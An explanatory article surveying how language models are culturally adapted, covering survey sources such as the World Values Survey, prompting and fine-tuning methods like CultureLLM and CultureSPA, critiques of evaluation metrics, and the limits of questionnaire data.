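# Data sources and methods for culturally adapting language models beyond survey responses

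## What does it mean to adapt a language model to a culture?

Cultural adaptation means changing a language model's answers or behaviour, through prompting or further training, to suit a specific cultural community. Researchers attempt it because people worldwide ask the same few models everyday questions, many of which have no single good answer. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his widowed mother wants to move in and his wife has doubts. In some communities, a sensible adviser would take the move for granted and help the couple plan the rooms, while in others the adviser would first ask what care the mother needs and whether she could get it in her own home.

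The chatbot's reply can fail to reflect the community's values, or what people consider important, which here includes how much a mother's wish should weigh against the peace of her son's household. It can fail to reflect behaviour and norms, meaning what people do and what they expect of one another. It can also fail to reflect local knowledge that any adult there has, such as which sibling usually takes a parent in, or what the neighbours conclude when a family chooses a care home.

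A culture's practices and its values are different targets, and the first don't always reveal the second. Pew Research Center's *Older people are more likely to live alone in the U.S.* reports that across 130 countries and territories, 38% of people aged 60 and over live with extended family. The figure is 6% in the United States and about 70% in India. These differences may partly reflect how much each society values its elders, but they also reflect practical needs. Living together lets families share expenses and chores, as Pew points out, and families provide more support where governments provide little for older people. A son may house his mother because he cannot pay two rents, so his living arrangement alone doesn't show what he values.

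*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests of models on a similar division, taken from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, between values (what people believe) and practices (what people do). It tests practices with two sets of questions. CulturalBench covers facts, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. NormAd contains short everyday scenarios, each with a verdict on whether the conduct is acceptable in a given country. In one scenario, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner table, and the model has to judge whether that was acceptable in India. There is a case for separating the two sets, since a model can store the fact about left hands and still fail to apply it to Sarah's conduct.

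Papers on "cultural alignment" often pursue different goals. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and sorts them by the ability each one tries to measure or improve. It lists predicting how a population answers a value survey, behaving in line with a culture's values, and knowing facts about the culture as separate abilities. A model could predict survey answers perfectly and still give useless advice to someone from that culture.

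### Country, language and religion as stand-ins

Hardly any of this research defines culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed about 90 papers and found no explicit definition in any of them. Instead, the papers used datasets grouped by a convenient label, with 37 using region, 35 language, and 17 both. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this is sensible because a usable definition is hard to find, and they mainly ask researchers to be open about which facet of culture their data represent. That seems fair, but each label leaves out things that matter to the family in the example.

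A country label averages over the different communities within a country. According to Pew Research Center, 10% of older people in Canada live with extended family, but among Canadian Hindus the share is 47%. In Nigeria, the average Muslim lives in a household of 8.7 people and the average Christian in one of 5.9, though Pew warns that the effect of religion there is hard to separate from the effects of law, schooling and regional history.

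Several peoples may share a language, so language does not reliably identify a culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can stand for its dominant culture, although people speak French in Senegal as well as in France, and Egyptians may well express their opinions online in English. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane, which is a nearly safe assumption. They deliberately leave Portuguese ambiguous to test whether a model's answers lean towards Portugal or Brazil. *CultureLLM* (2024), a project that trains models on survey answers, acknowledges that language is only a part of culture. It defends using language as a proxy partly on the ground that no test sets could be found for Morocco or Jordan. That is a practical constraint, and it gives no evidence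 that a shared language represents Moroccan culture.

Fluency also does not guarantee that a model fits a culture. Agarwal and colleagues tested six models built for India (Gajendra-7B, Airavata-7B, Aryabhatta-8B, Nanda-10B, Krutrim-2-12B and Sarvam-M-24B) and found that an average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of them.

Religion groups together people whose daily lives have little in common. According to Pew Research Center, the average Muslim lives in a household of 6.4 people worldwide, 4.1 in Europe and about 14 in Senegal. Senegalese Christians, at about nine, are closer in household size to Senegalese Muslims than European Muslims are. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that researchers take their categories from Western debates about diversity and so tend to miss caste, which may matter more to an Indian family than several of the categories they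 use.

### What the surveys ask

Research on adapting models to values draws most heavily on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated cross-national questionnaire on values and beliefs. More than 450,000 people in 120 countries have answered it since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. According to the WVS documentation, national teams for the seventh wave (2017 to 2022) sampled each country's adult population, aiming for an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in the smallest countries. All teams work from one English master questionnaire, which they must translate into every language that at least 15% of the country's people speak. Most interviews are still face to face.

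One survey item comes close to the mother's request. *Family policy from a global perspective* gives its wording as "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents," and respondents answer on a five-point scale. The response distribution is the share of a population that chooses each answer. The table shows this distribution for two countries, calculated from the raw counts in the World Values Survey (2023) data files.

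| Answer | China, 2018 (3,036 people) | Germany, 2017–18 (1,528 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 62.0% | 10.5% |
| Agree | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0.6% | 15.1% |
| Disagree | 0.9% | 28.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 0.0% (one person) | 8.0% |
| Don't know or no answer | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A chatbot that assumes its user accepts the duty will seldom sound wrong to a Chinese user. In the German data from the World Values Survey, 48% agree and 36% disagree, so almost any generalisation about what Germans believe will be false of a large part of the country. A developer also can't assume that China's neighbours share its answer. King's College London's *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* (2023) compares weighted results for 24 countries, and Japan comes last on this item with 26% agreement, below Sweden (30%) and the United Kingdom (31%). Even in China, the item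 doesn't settle the man's question, because long-term care might mean money, visits or a hired nurse, and the statement does not mention moving in.

Hundreds of such items are hard to take in at once, so social scientists have condensed them. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten WVS questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival to self-expression, which the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* explains as running from a concern with getting by to trust and self-realisation. The science news service idw describes this second axis partly in terms of independence from obligations to kin, which is also the issue in the man's dilemma. The latest edition of the map covers 111 societies. The World Values Survey reports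 that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable since the early 1980s, though many countries have moved towards the secular and self-expressive corner. The map is easy to read, and researchers can place a model on it next to the countries. But it reduces each country to a single point, so it can't show divisions within a country, such as the German split in the table.

Hofstede's dimensions work in a similar way. Hofstede scored nations on scales such as individualism versus collectivism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power), using questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970.

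The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory starts with individuals and identifies ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so a person who ranks tradition high tends to rank stimulation low. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports that individuals differ a good deal in their priorities, but the average order of the ten values is similar in most societies. If so, two communities may both prize benevolence and still disagree about what to do in a particular situation, and a model that had learned only their average priorities would have little information for predicting how they differ.

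GlobalOpinionQA is the one instrument in this group that researchers made for language models. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, together with the answers people gave in each country. For every question they compare two distributions: the share of a country's respondents who chose each option, and the probability that the model assigns to each option. The score for a model and a country is

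similarity = average over all questions of (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions),

where the distance is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The same formula can compare two countries. For the Chinese and German answers in the table, leaving out people who gave none, it yields about 0.40 with logarithms to base 2, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap.

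Durmus and colleagues say they chose surveys because social scientists had already designed the questions, people in many countries had answered the same ones, and a program can score multiple-choice answers without human interpretation. The data are also free, and the Institute for Social Research's *WVS World Values Survey* attributes much of the survey's influence to free access. Researchers can also say how many Germans answered, when, and how the interviewers found them, which they can't do for a collection of web pages. An ethnographer's notes might reveal far more about one person, but there is no obvious way to compare them numerically with a model's output. However, nobody designed these questionnaires to test models, and Durmus and colleagues call their validity for that purpose limited.

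### How developers change a model

A model has a cultural slant before anyone adapts it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and the model learns from the ways of life recorded there. Developers then usually collect preference data, in which people judge which of several responses is better, and train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. The model therefore also learns the raters' idea of a good answer. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues studied in 2023 had learned mostly from English text, and most of its raters were North American. Its answers to the survey questions were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

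Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one country's survey answers. Chakraborty and colleagues find that it is by far the most common training method in the field. An adapter is a small set of added weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that the developer trains for one purpose, here one culture, while the rest of the model stays fixed. A company could therefore run one model and switch between German and Chinese adapters.

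In prompting, the user or developer names the community in the request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Durmus and colleagues did this by putting "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before each item. This moved the model's answers towards the named country, though sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time without a country in the prompt, and 73.9% of the time when asked to respond as a Russian would. With the Russian prompt, it almost never chose "morally acceptable", the answer of 42.1% of Russians, and it justified answering "unacceptable" by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

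### Describing a view and endorsing it

The Russian prompt calls for a description, which can be right or wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly define cultural alignment as reproducing a population's distribution of views over many topics. The man with the widowed mother, however, is asking what to do, and averaging a 48% to 36% split does not produce advice. To advise him well, a model must take a position on what he owes his mother or help him work out his own, and he may be in the minority in his country.

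The gap is wider when acting on a view would hurt someone. King's College London reports that 38% of people in Nigeria consider it justifiable for parents to beat their children, compared with fewer than 10% in most of the 18 countries with comparable data. If a researcher asks a model about Nigerian attitudes, it should give that figure. If a mother in Lagos asks how to handle a disobedient son, the figure does not require the model to recommend a beating, and most Nigerians would not want it to. The same adapted model may get both requests, and a developer who trains it only to match the survey has not decided how it should respond to the second.

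Developers have not settled how far a model's own manner and values should follow the user's culture. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, an analysis of 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. After controlling for task, topic and the values users expressed, it found that replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. Nobody chose this difference, and Anthropic says it is not yet sure how much of the variation is desirable, and that deciding would require finding out what speakers of each language want.

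## What happens when a model is trained on survey answers?

Survey results are usually percentages, but language models learn from text, so developers first have to turn the results into training examples. How they do this determines much of what the model can learn. *CultureLLM* gives the model one answer to each question for each culture. Other projects give it the full distribution of responses, while *CultureSPA* takes only the questions from the survey and has the model write the answers.

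### One answer per culture

CultureLLM rewrites 50 WVS questions, including the one on adult children's duty of care, as requests to pick a numbered option. The questions are the same for all nine cultures in the project (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and only the answers differ. For example, the English model learns to answer "disagree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, while the Arabic model learns to answer "strongly agree".

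Fifty examples are too few to train on, so GPT-4 generates more from them. It rephrases each question, and a filter compares the old and new sentences numerically and discards any rewrite whose meaning seems to have changed. GPT-4 then suggests synonyms for single words in the remaining sentences, and the same filter checks the results. With five rewrites per question and two word-level variants of each, 50 questions become 500, each with the same answer as the original question.

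The filter is lenient. One of the paper's examples of a good rewrite turns making one's parents proud into hoping "to bring vanity to my parents". Still, 50 readers who had specialised in English rated the similarity of 100 sampled pairs at 4.6 out of 5 on average. A bigger limit is that paraphrasing adds new wording but no new information, so the model is still trained on only 50 opinions per culture. Increasing the number of generated examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered performance on every task.

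The team then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-3.5 (0613) for each culture, at about $6 each, and one joint model for all nine. They tested the models on 59 datasets, where the task was mostly to label texts, for example as offensive, hateful or spam. The separate models scored 8.1% higher on average than the original GPT-3.5 and came close to the GPT-4 of late 2023, while the joint model improved on the original by a little over 4%.

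The replies printed in the paper suggest one reason for the gain. GPT-3.5 often discussed several readings of a post or said it could not judge without context, whereas CultureLLM picked a label. The team interprets this as closer cultural fit. That may be right, but training on 500 multiple-choice exercises would teach a model to pick an option whatever culture the answers came from, and a model that declines to judge scores nothing on a labelling test.

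Reducing a culture to one answer also discards most of the survey data. For Arabic, the team averaged the answers of Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish those of Mexico and Argentina, after checking that the paired countries broadly agreed. An average can mislead even within one country. On the duty of care, German respondents average 2.9 on the five-point scale, which is closest to "neither agree nor disagree", but only 15% of them gave that answer. Using their most common answer, "agree", would represent only 37% of them.

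### Training on the whole distribution

A model can learn the spread of answers instead, because it never produces just one word internally. Before it writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, make use of this. One of their prompts asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics and lists four lettered options. In the survey, 15% of Andorrans were very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The researchers read off the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and train the model to reduce

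loss = sum over options of (share of people × log(share of people ÷ model's probability)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. For the German answers on the duty of care, a model that puts 96% on "agree" and 1% on each other option has a loss of about 1.4 (with natural logarithms). A model with no information about the answers, which spreads its probability evenly over the five options, has a loss of about 0.16. Training on single answers pushes the model towards the first prediction, even though it describes the German answers much less accurately.

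Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the response distribution of each of 22 groups within the United States, such as Southerners, Republicans or people without a high-school diploma. They trained Llama-2-7B on these data and had it predict answers to OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. They measured the error as a Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the predictions would have to move along the answer scale to match the real answers.

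| Prediction for OpinionQA | Distance from real answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompt only | 0.173 |
| Trained on the most common answer | 0.163 |
| Trained on the full distribution | 0.106 |
| A random resample of the same respondents | 0.031 |

Training on the most common answer, which Suh and colleagues identify as CultureLLM's approach, barely improved on the prompt. The comparison favours their own method, which trains on the distribution of answers, because it tests how well a model predicts that distribution. Still, training on one answer per question is a poor way to make a model reflect how divided a population is.

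Full-distribution training cut the error by at least 32% compared with the best prompting method for all four base models in the study (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B). The improvement carried over to groups outside the training data, including every age group. After training, prompts naming groups with similar schooling produced more similar predictions than prompts naming groups with very different schooling, which matches the pattern in the real answers. The untrained Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern.

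It is less clear whether a model learns as much about countries. Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and other questions. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 0.61 to 0.82. For African countries it had not trained on, it scored 0.88 on questions from its training and 0.78 on new questions.

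The researchers also ran the test with a randomly chosen country in each prompt, so that a question about Kenya might name Peru instead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.79. By that measure, about four-fifths of its improvement had nothing to do with which country the prompt named. For the other six models (two Vicuna-1.5 models, the base version of Llama-3-8B and three DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models), the share was between roughly half and nine-tenths. Some of this is expected, since people in different countries answer many questions alike, and naming the wrong country then causes little error. Cao and colleagues stress the part of the improvement that disappeared, which they reasonably take as evidence that the models had become more sensitive to countries. But the larger part looks like knowledge of how people answer surveys in general. The models' predictions also varied less from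 country to country than real answers do.

Neither project produces a chatbot. Cao and colleagues say that their models are good only for predicting survey results and that they can't claim any benefit for general use.

### Training on the model's own answers

Survey data are scarce for many countries, and *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, CultureSPA, that tries to do without survey answers. The researchers give Llama-3-8B-Instruct sample questions from a set of 260 in the World Values Survey (WVS) and have it generate about 13,000 new ones. The model answers each question once with no culture in the prompt, and then once as a person from each of 18 countries. If naming the country changes the answer, the researchers keep the new answer as a training example; otherwise they drop it. They then fine-tune the same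 model on the remaining 62,127 examples.

CultureSPA's selection rule treats an answer as representative of a country if it changes when the prompt names that country. But a stereotyped answer also changes when the country is named, so the rule would keep errors like the one in the previous section, where the Russian prompt led a model to overstate Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults more than twofold.

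Xu and colleagues scored the model by how close its chosen options came to each country's most common answers in the WVS, with 100 as a perfect score. Naming the country in the prompt raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 62.3 to 66.2, and CultureSPA training raised it to 67.3. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gained more, from 61.7 to 65.6. The selection rule seems to matter, since training on the unchanged answers made the model fit Asian and African countries worse. Llama reached the same score with one sample question per topic instead of the full 260, so the survey itself seems to matter little. Because the final test consists of WVS questions, the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more useful for anything else.

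*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, a September 2026 working paper by Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, distinguishes whether a model has learned its training signal from whether it resembles people. The researchers took country scores from the Global Preferences Survey on six traits, including trust, patience and altruism, and kept only whether each score was above or below zero. For trust, a country's sign determined whether its adapter learned to prefer the more or the less trusting of two machine-written responses. The researchers then put WVS questions to 16 of these adapters, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without naming any country. On trust, every adapter with a positive sign scored above every adapter with a negative one, so the adapters had learned that signal. But the comparison with how people in those countries had answered the same WVS questions was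 inconclusive, and results for the other traits were mixed.

### Adding Wikipedia and everyday scenarios

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CultureLLM's training data and its 59 test sets to test whether descriptions of a culture would work better than survey answers. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten settings, which paired a language with one or two countries: Arabic (Iraq and Jordan), Bengali (Bangladesh), Chinese (China), English (United States), German (Germany), Greek (Greece), Korean (South Korea), Portuguese (Brazil), Spanish (Argentina and Mexico) and Turkish (Turkey). The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main comparison uses their instruction-tuned versions (marked IT), which have had extra training in following requests.

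The adapters were trained on the WVS, Wikipedia, NormAd, or a mixture. The Wikipedia material is one article per setting, such as "Culture of Greece". *NormAd* (2024) turns etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a reference guide to customs and etiquette, into scenarios in English, each with a rule of thumb and the broader value behind it. After three rounds of automatic filtering to remove inconsistent items, people validated the dataset, and a small number of human participants tried the task. Each NormAd training example contains a scenario, background on the country's etiquette, and an explanation, while a WVS example contains only a question and an option.

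The three sources do not always describe the same people. The Portuguese setting represents Brazil, but its Wikipedia article is "Culture of Portugal". Argentina and Mexico are paired with "Culture of Spain", and the United States with "Culture of England". Any result for Wikipedia may therefore be due as much to this choice of articles as to the use of an encyclopedia. The amount of data also differs widely, with 239 NormAd samples for the Arabic adapter and 27 for the Korean one.

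### Does each adapter suit its own culture best?

If the adapters have learned about their cultures, the Korean one should do best on the Korean tests and the Greek one on the Greek tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues turn this expectation into a score for cultural distinctiveness, which they call C-DIST. It starts from each adapter's F1 on each culture's tests. F1 is a common measure of labelling accuracy that falls both when a model misses offensive posts and when it flags harmless ones. For every culture, they divide the F1 of its own adapter by the best F1 that any adapter achieves on that culture's tests. The average of these ratios is C-DIST:

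C-DIST = (1/n) × sum over cultures i of [M(i, i) ÷ max over k of M(k, i)],

where n is the number of cultures and M(k, i) is the F1 of culture k's adapter on culture i's tests. A made-up example with two cultures shows how it works.

| | Tests for A | Tests for B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Adapter B | 0.50 | 0.30 |

On the tests for A, the home adapter scores 0.40 and the best adapter 0.50, a ratio of 0.8. On the tests for B, the home adapter's 0.30 matches the best score, a ratio of 1.0. C-DIST is therefore (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.9.

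That score seems high for a poor result, since adapter B beats adapter A on A's home tests and only ties with it on B's own. Identical adapters, or even ten untrained copies of the same model, would tie on every test and get a C-DIST of 1.0, the maximum. C-DIST drops when a foreign adapter beats the home one, so a low value is informative, but a high value can mean either that each adapter suits its culture or that the adapters hardly differ.

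The table gives C-DIST first and then the average F1 (as a percentage) for every combination of data.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Qwen2.5-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | – / 30.00 | – / 40.43 | – / 49.13 |
| WVS | 0.76 / 29.61 | 0.81 / 39.22 | 0.92 / 48.05 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 / 35.39 | 0.83 / 36.67 | 0.89 / 44.21 |
| NormAd | 0.85 / 38.42 | 0.79 / 37.10 | 0.91 / 48.31 |
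| WVS + Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.19 | 0.80 / 37.25 | 0.90 / 46.00 |
| WVS + NormAd | 0.89 / 40.94 | 0.83 / 40.01 | 0.94 / 47.67 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.21 | 0.73 / 37.90 | 0.86 / 44.13 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding Wikipedia and NormAd "consistently" improves distinctiveness, but their figures support this only for NormAd. Adding NormAd to the WVS raised C-DIST in all three models, though by only 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia lowered C-DIST in those two models, and the mixture of all three sources never scored higher than the WVS alone. These results are odd if the survey's weakness was a lack of narrative, since adding more narrative made the scores worse.

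Llama had the largest rise in C-DIST, from 0.76 to 0.89, when NormAd was added to the WVS training data, but there is little sign that this matched its adapters to their cultures. The paper's appendix reports how every Llama adapter did on every culture's tests. After training on the WVS alone, a culture's own adapter was the best one in two cultures out of ten, Chinese and Spanish. After training on both datasets, it was the best only in Spanish. C-DIST still rose because the adapters became closer in strength, so each culture's own adapter lost by a smaller margin. With the WVS alone, the Spanish adapter had come first on eight of the ten cultures' tests, including the Arabic, Bengali and Greek ones. It had presumably learned something useful for labelling posts in general, since Mexican and Argentine opinions are unlikely to help a model recognise insults in Bengali.

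The paper's other argument that the WVS blurs cultures is based on maps of the training texts, in which a separate language model places texts with similar meanings close together. Most cultures overlap on the WVS map, but the texts were bound to look alike because CultureLLM's data contain the same questions for every culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues acknowledge that the maps for Wikipedia and NormAd show no clear separation either.

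### What the adapters did learn

WVS training slightly lowered average F1 in all three instruction-tuned models. For Gemma and Qwen, no combination of training data matched the score from a plain prompt. Only Llama, which had started with the lowest score, improved clearly with any combination.

Llama did poorly partly because it often repeated the post it was supposed to label, or broke off, instead of answering. WVS training cut the share of unusable answers from 21.20% to 10.82% in the instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-IT. In the base version, the share fell from 20.12% to 14.68% and F1 rose from 23.77 to 27.21. Some of that improvement must come from learning to reply in the required form, which is also Adilazuarda and colleagues' explanation. In the instruction-tuned version, the extra usable answers did not raise the average score, so many of them were presumably wrong.

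The researchers also trained one adapter on the WVS answers of all ten cultures mixed together. On Llama-3.1-8B-IT it averaged 34.57, compared with 27.98 for the separate adapters in the corresponding table. If the benefit came from each culture's own opinions, mixing them should have lowered the average, so this result also suggests that the benefit comes from something else. CultureSPA likewise worked slightly better with one joint model than with separate ones, but CultureLLM worked better with separate models when using GPT-3.5, so the question is open.

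Adding NormAd raised Llama's F1 by 11 points over the WVS alone. A drop in unusable answers is less likely to explain this gain, since they fell only from 10.82% to 8.91%. Llama may have learned real norms from NormAd's stories. It may also have helped that the task is to judge whether someone's conduct in a story is acceptable, which is close to judging whether a post is offensive. The second explanation fits better with the finding that nine of the ten home adapters did worse than a foreign one. One control would be to train each adapter on another culture's stories and measure how much of the gain remains, similar to how Cao and colleagues swapped the country in the prompt.

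The form of the answers also accounts for the large swings in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Adilazuarda and colleagues included it to see whether cultural training damages a model's factual knowledge. Without cultural training, Llama-3.1-8B-IT scored 45.38. It scored 42.78 after WVS training, 19.63 after NormAd alone, and 50.43 after both together. Gemma fell to 8.07 with NormAd alone and reached 64.94 with all three sources. Gemma is very unlikely to have lost its factual knowledge through NormAd training and regained it from survey questions. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave unusable answers to 72.3% of the MMLU questions and Gemma to 82.7%. When the training data included the WVS, neither model gave any unusable answers. Survey items are also multiple-choice questions, and training on them seems to keep the model choosing one of the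 options. Llama's smaller drop after WVS training can't have this cause, because all its answers were usable, so the training may have interfered with its knowledge to some extent.

### Is spotting offensive posts a test of values?

There is a reasonable case for testing survey-trained models on detecting offensive posts. What counts as an insult depends on local norms, and a company that moderates posts in Turkey needs a model whose judgements suit Turkish users. The test sets also contain real posts in many languages, which makes them closer to practical use than more survey questions.

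But much of what the 59 test sets measure has little to do with values. The Arabic, Chinese and Turkish tests include spam detection. Three of the six sets counted as Korean (AbuseEval, CADD and Waseem) began as collections of English posts from Twitter and Reddit. Even when a post is an insult in the local language, detecting it requires knowledge of slang, which CultureLLM's 50 questions about parents, migration or religion don't teach. A model could reproduce every opinion of the average Korean and still miss a Korean slur, or recognise the slur from its pretraining but be unable to predict how Koreans feel about caring for their parents.

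So scores on these tests don't show whether survey training conveyed a culture's values. The test sets come from separate projects, each with its own posts and labelling rules. To test values, researchers would need raters from two cultures to label the same posts, and would then compare the model's labels with theirs where the raters disagree. On those posts, the labels from an adapter that had learned its culture's values should match those of that culture's raters. Better labelling ability alone would not be expected to produce that match.

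## How well do questionnaire answers capture a culture?

A model that reproduced a survey perfectly would still be only as good a guide to a culture as the survey itself. The survey's value as a guide depends partly on whether people's answers match their behavior. When 98% of a Chinese sample agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, they may or may not act that way themselves. Psychologists and political scientists have argued for decades over how well such answers predict behavior.

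### What surveys do well

A survey team can report who answered and how it found them. According to the World Values Survey (2019), one national team in the sixth wave drew city blocks at random in each part of its sample, then 20 households in each block. In each household it interviewed the person with the most recent birthday, which stops interviewers from just talking to whoever opens the door. The team then compared the sample with the population and weighted the responses to correct for the differences.

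Random sampling also lets researchers estimate how far chance could have distorted a result. In a simple random sample of 1,528 people, the margin of error for the 48% of Germans who agree with the duty of care is about 2.5 percentage points, and it is somewhat larger in a clustered sample. The German disagreement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly resampled survey respondents and compared how support varied from topic to topic. The resamples correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and were more consistent than the language models' answers in the same study.

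Many of the questions have stayed the same since the early 1980s, as the World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020) notes, so researchers can tell lasting differences from passing ones. National scores also correlate with facts that did not come from questionnaires. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), by Heine, Lehman and colleagues, who are critics of such surveys, reports that Hofstede's individualism scores correlate with whether a country's main language lets speakers leave out pronouns, and with whether people's well-being depends more on pleasant feelings or on meeting social norms. Likert scales are graded answer options, such as "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly".

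### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People rate themselves against those around them, so comparing national averages of their answers can shrink a real difference between countries or even reverse it. Heine and colleagues explain this reference-group effect with an example about height. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country will probably call himself tall, and a man of 5 feet 11 in the second probably won't, even though he is taller. The same could happen when people rate how independent they are, but researchers can't check those ratings against a direct measurement as they can with height.

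The effect would explain why questionnaires do not reliably show East Asians to be more group-minded than North Americans, even though scholars in many fields describe them that way. Heine and colleagues found that of 76 comparisons in published studies, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance. Yet when they showed 14 university specialists on Japan the 23 items of one such questionnaire, most of the specialists expected the difference on every item.

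The researchers then gave this questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person completed it three times, once with no comparison named, once in comparison with "most Japanese" and once in comparison with "most North Americans".

| Comparison group in the question | Who scored as more independent | Who scored as more interdependent |
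|---|---|---|
| None | Canadians | No clear difference |
| People in the other country | Canadians | Japanese |
| People in their own country | No clear difference | Canadians |

Only the comparison with the other country produced the full difference that the specialists expected. But naming a foreign group may have prompted people to repeat stereotypes about it, so the researchers also analysed earlier answers from about 1,700 people whose questionnaires named no group. Within Canada, people of European descent scored as more independent and less interdependent than people of Asian descent. Within Japan, people who had spent time in the West differed in the same way from those who had not. The difference between Canadians and Japanese as a whole should have been larger, but Canadians scored higher on both scales. The differences within each country were small, and the Japanese who went abroad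 may have been more independent before they left. Still, without a reference-group effect, it is hard to explain why the expected pattern appeared within the countries but not between them.

Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute the effect. They tested it on social status, which they could compare with national wealth. If people judged their status only against their neighbours, the average rating should not rise with a country's GDP per person. In three large international datasets it rose strongly, and Kusano and Jami conclude that most people use a term like "middle class" in one absolute sense. Their result rules out the strongest version of the effect, in which neighbours are the only standard, but Heine and colleagues never defended that version, since they allow that people also look inward when they answer. Wealth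 may also be unusually easy to compare across countries, because people can see foreign living standards on television but have little idea how independent the average foreigner feels.

The item on the duty of care concerns a rule rather than the respondent, so the effect probably distorts its answers less than it would distort self-ratings. Heine and colleagues also point out that the effect does little to distort comparisons within a group that shares a standard. A developer can therefore rely more on a survey to show how Germans disagree with each other than to show how far Germans differ from Chinese people.

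People may also value what they lack. Heine and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Peng, Nisbett and Wong, in which Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals" and Americans were more likely than Chinese people to value humility. A model trained on those ratings would learn that Americans are humbler than Chinese people.

### Habits of answering, flattering answers and translation

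In some cultures people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so two people from different cultures with the same opinion may choose "agree" and "agree strongly". According to WHO's *Factors affecting cross-cultural comparability of subjective well-being measures*, people in some cultures may also favour certain numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers can hardly tell this habit from a real difference in well-being. The day of the survey also affects answers, as people tend to report higher well-being on Sundays, or on Fridays in Muslim societies.

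Response style distorts large differences between countries less than small ones. On the duty of care, Chinese respondents were far more likely than Germans to agree strongly, and response style could explain some of that gap. But over a third of Germans disagreed, compared with hardly any Chinese respondents, and avoiding extreme answers would not turn agreement into disagreement.

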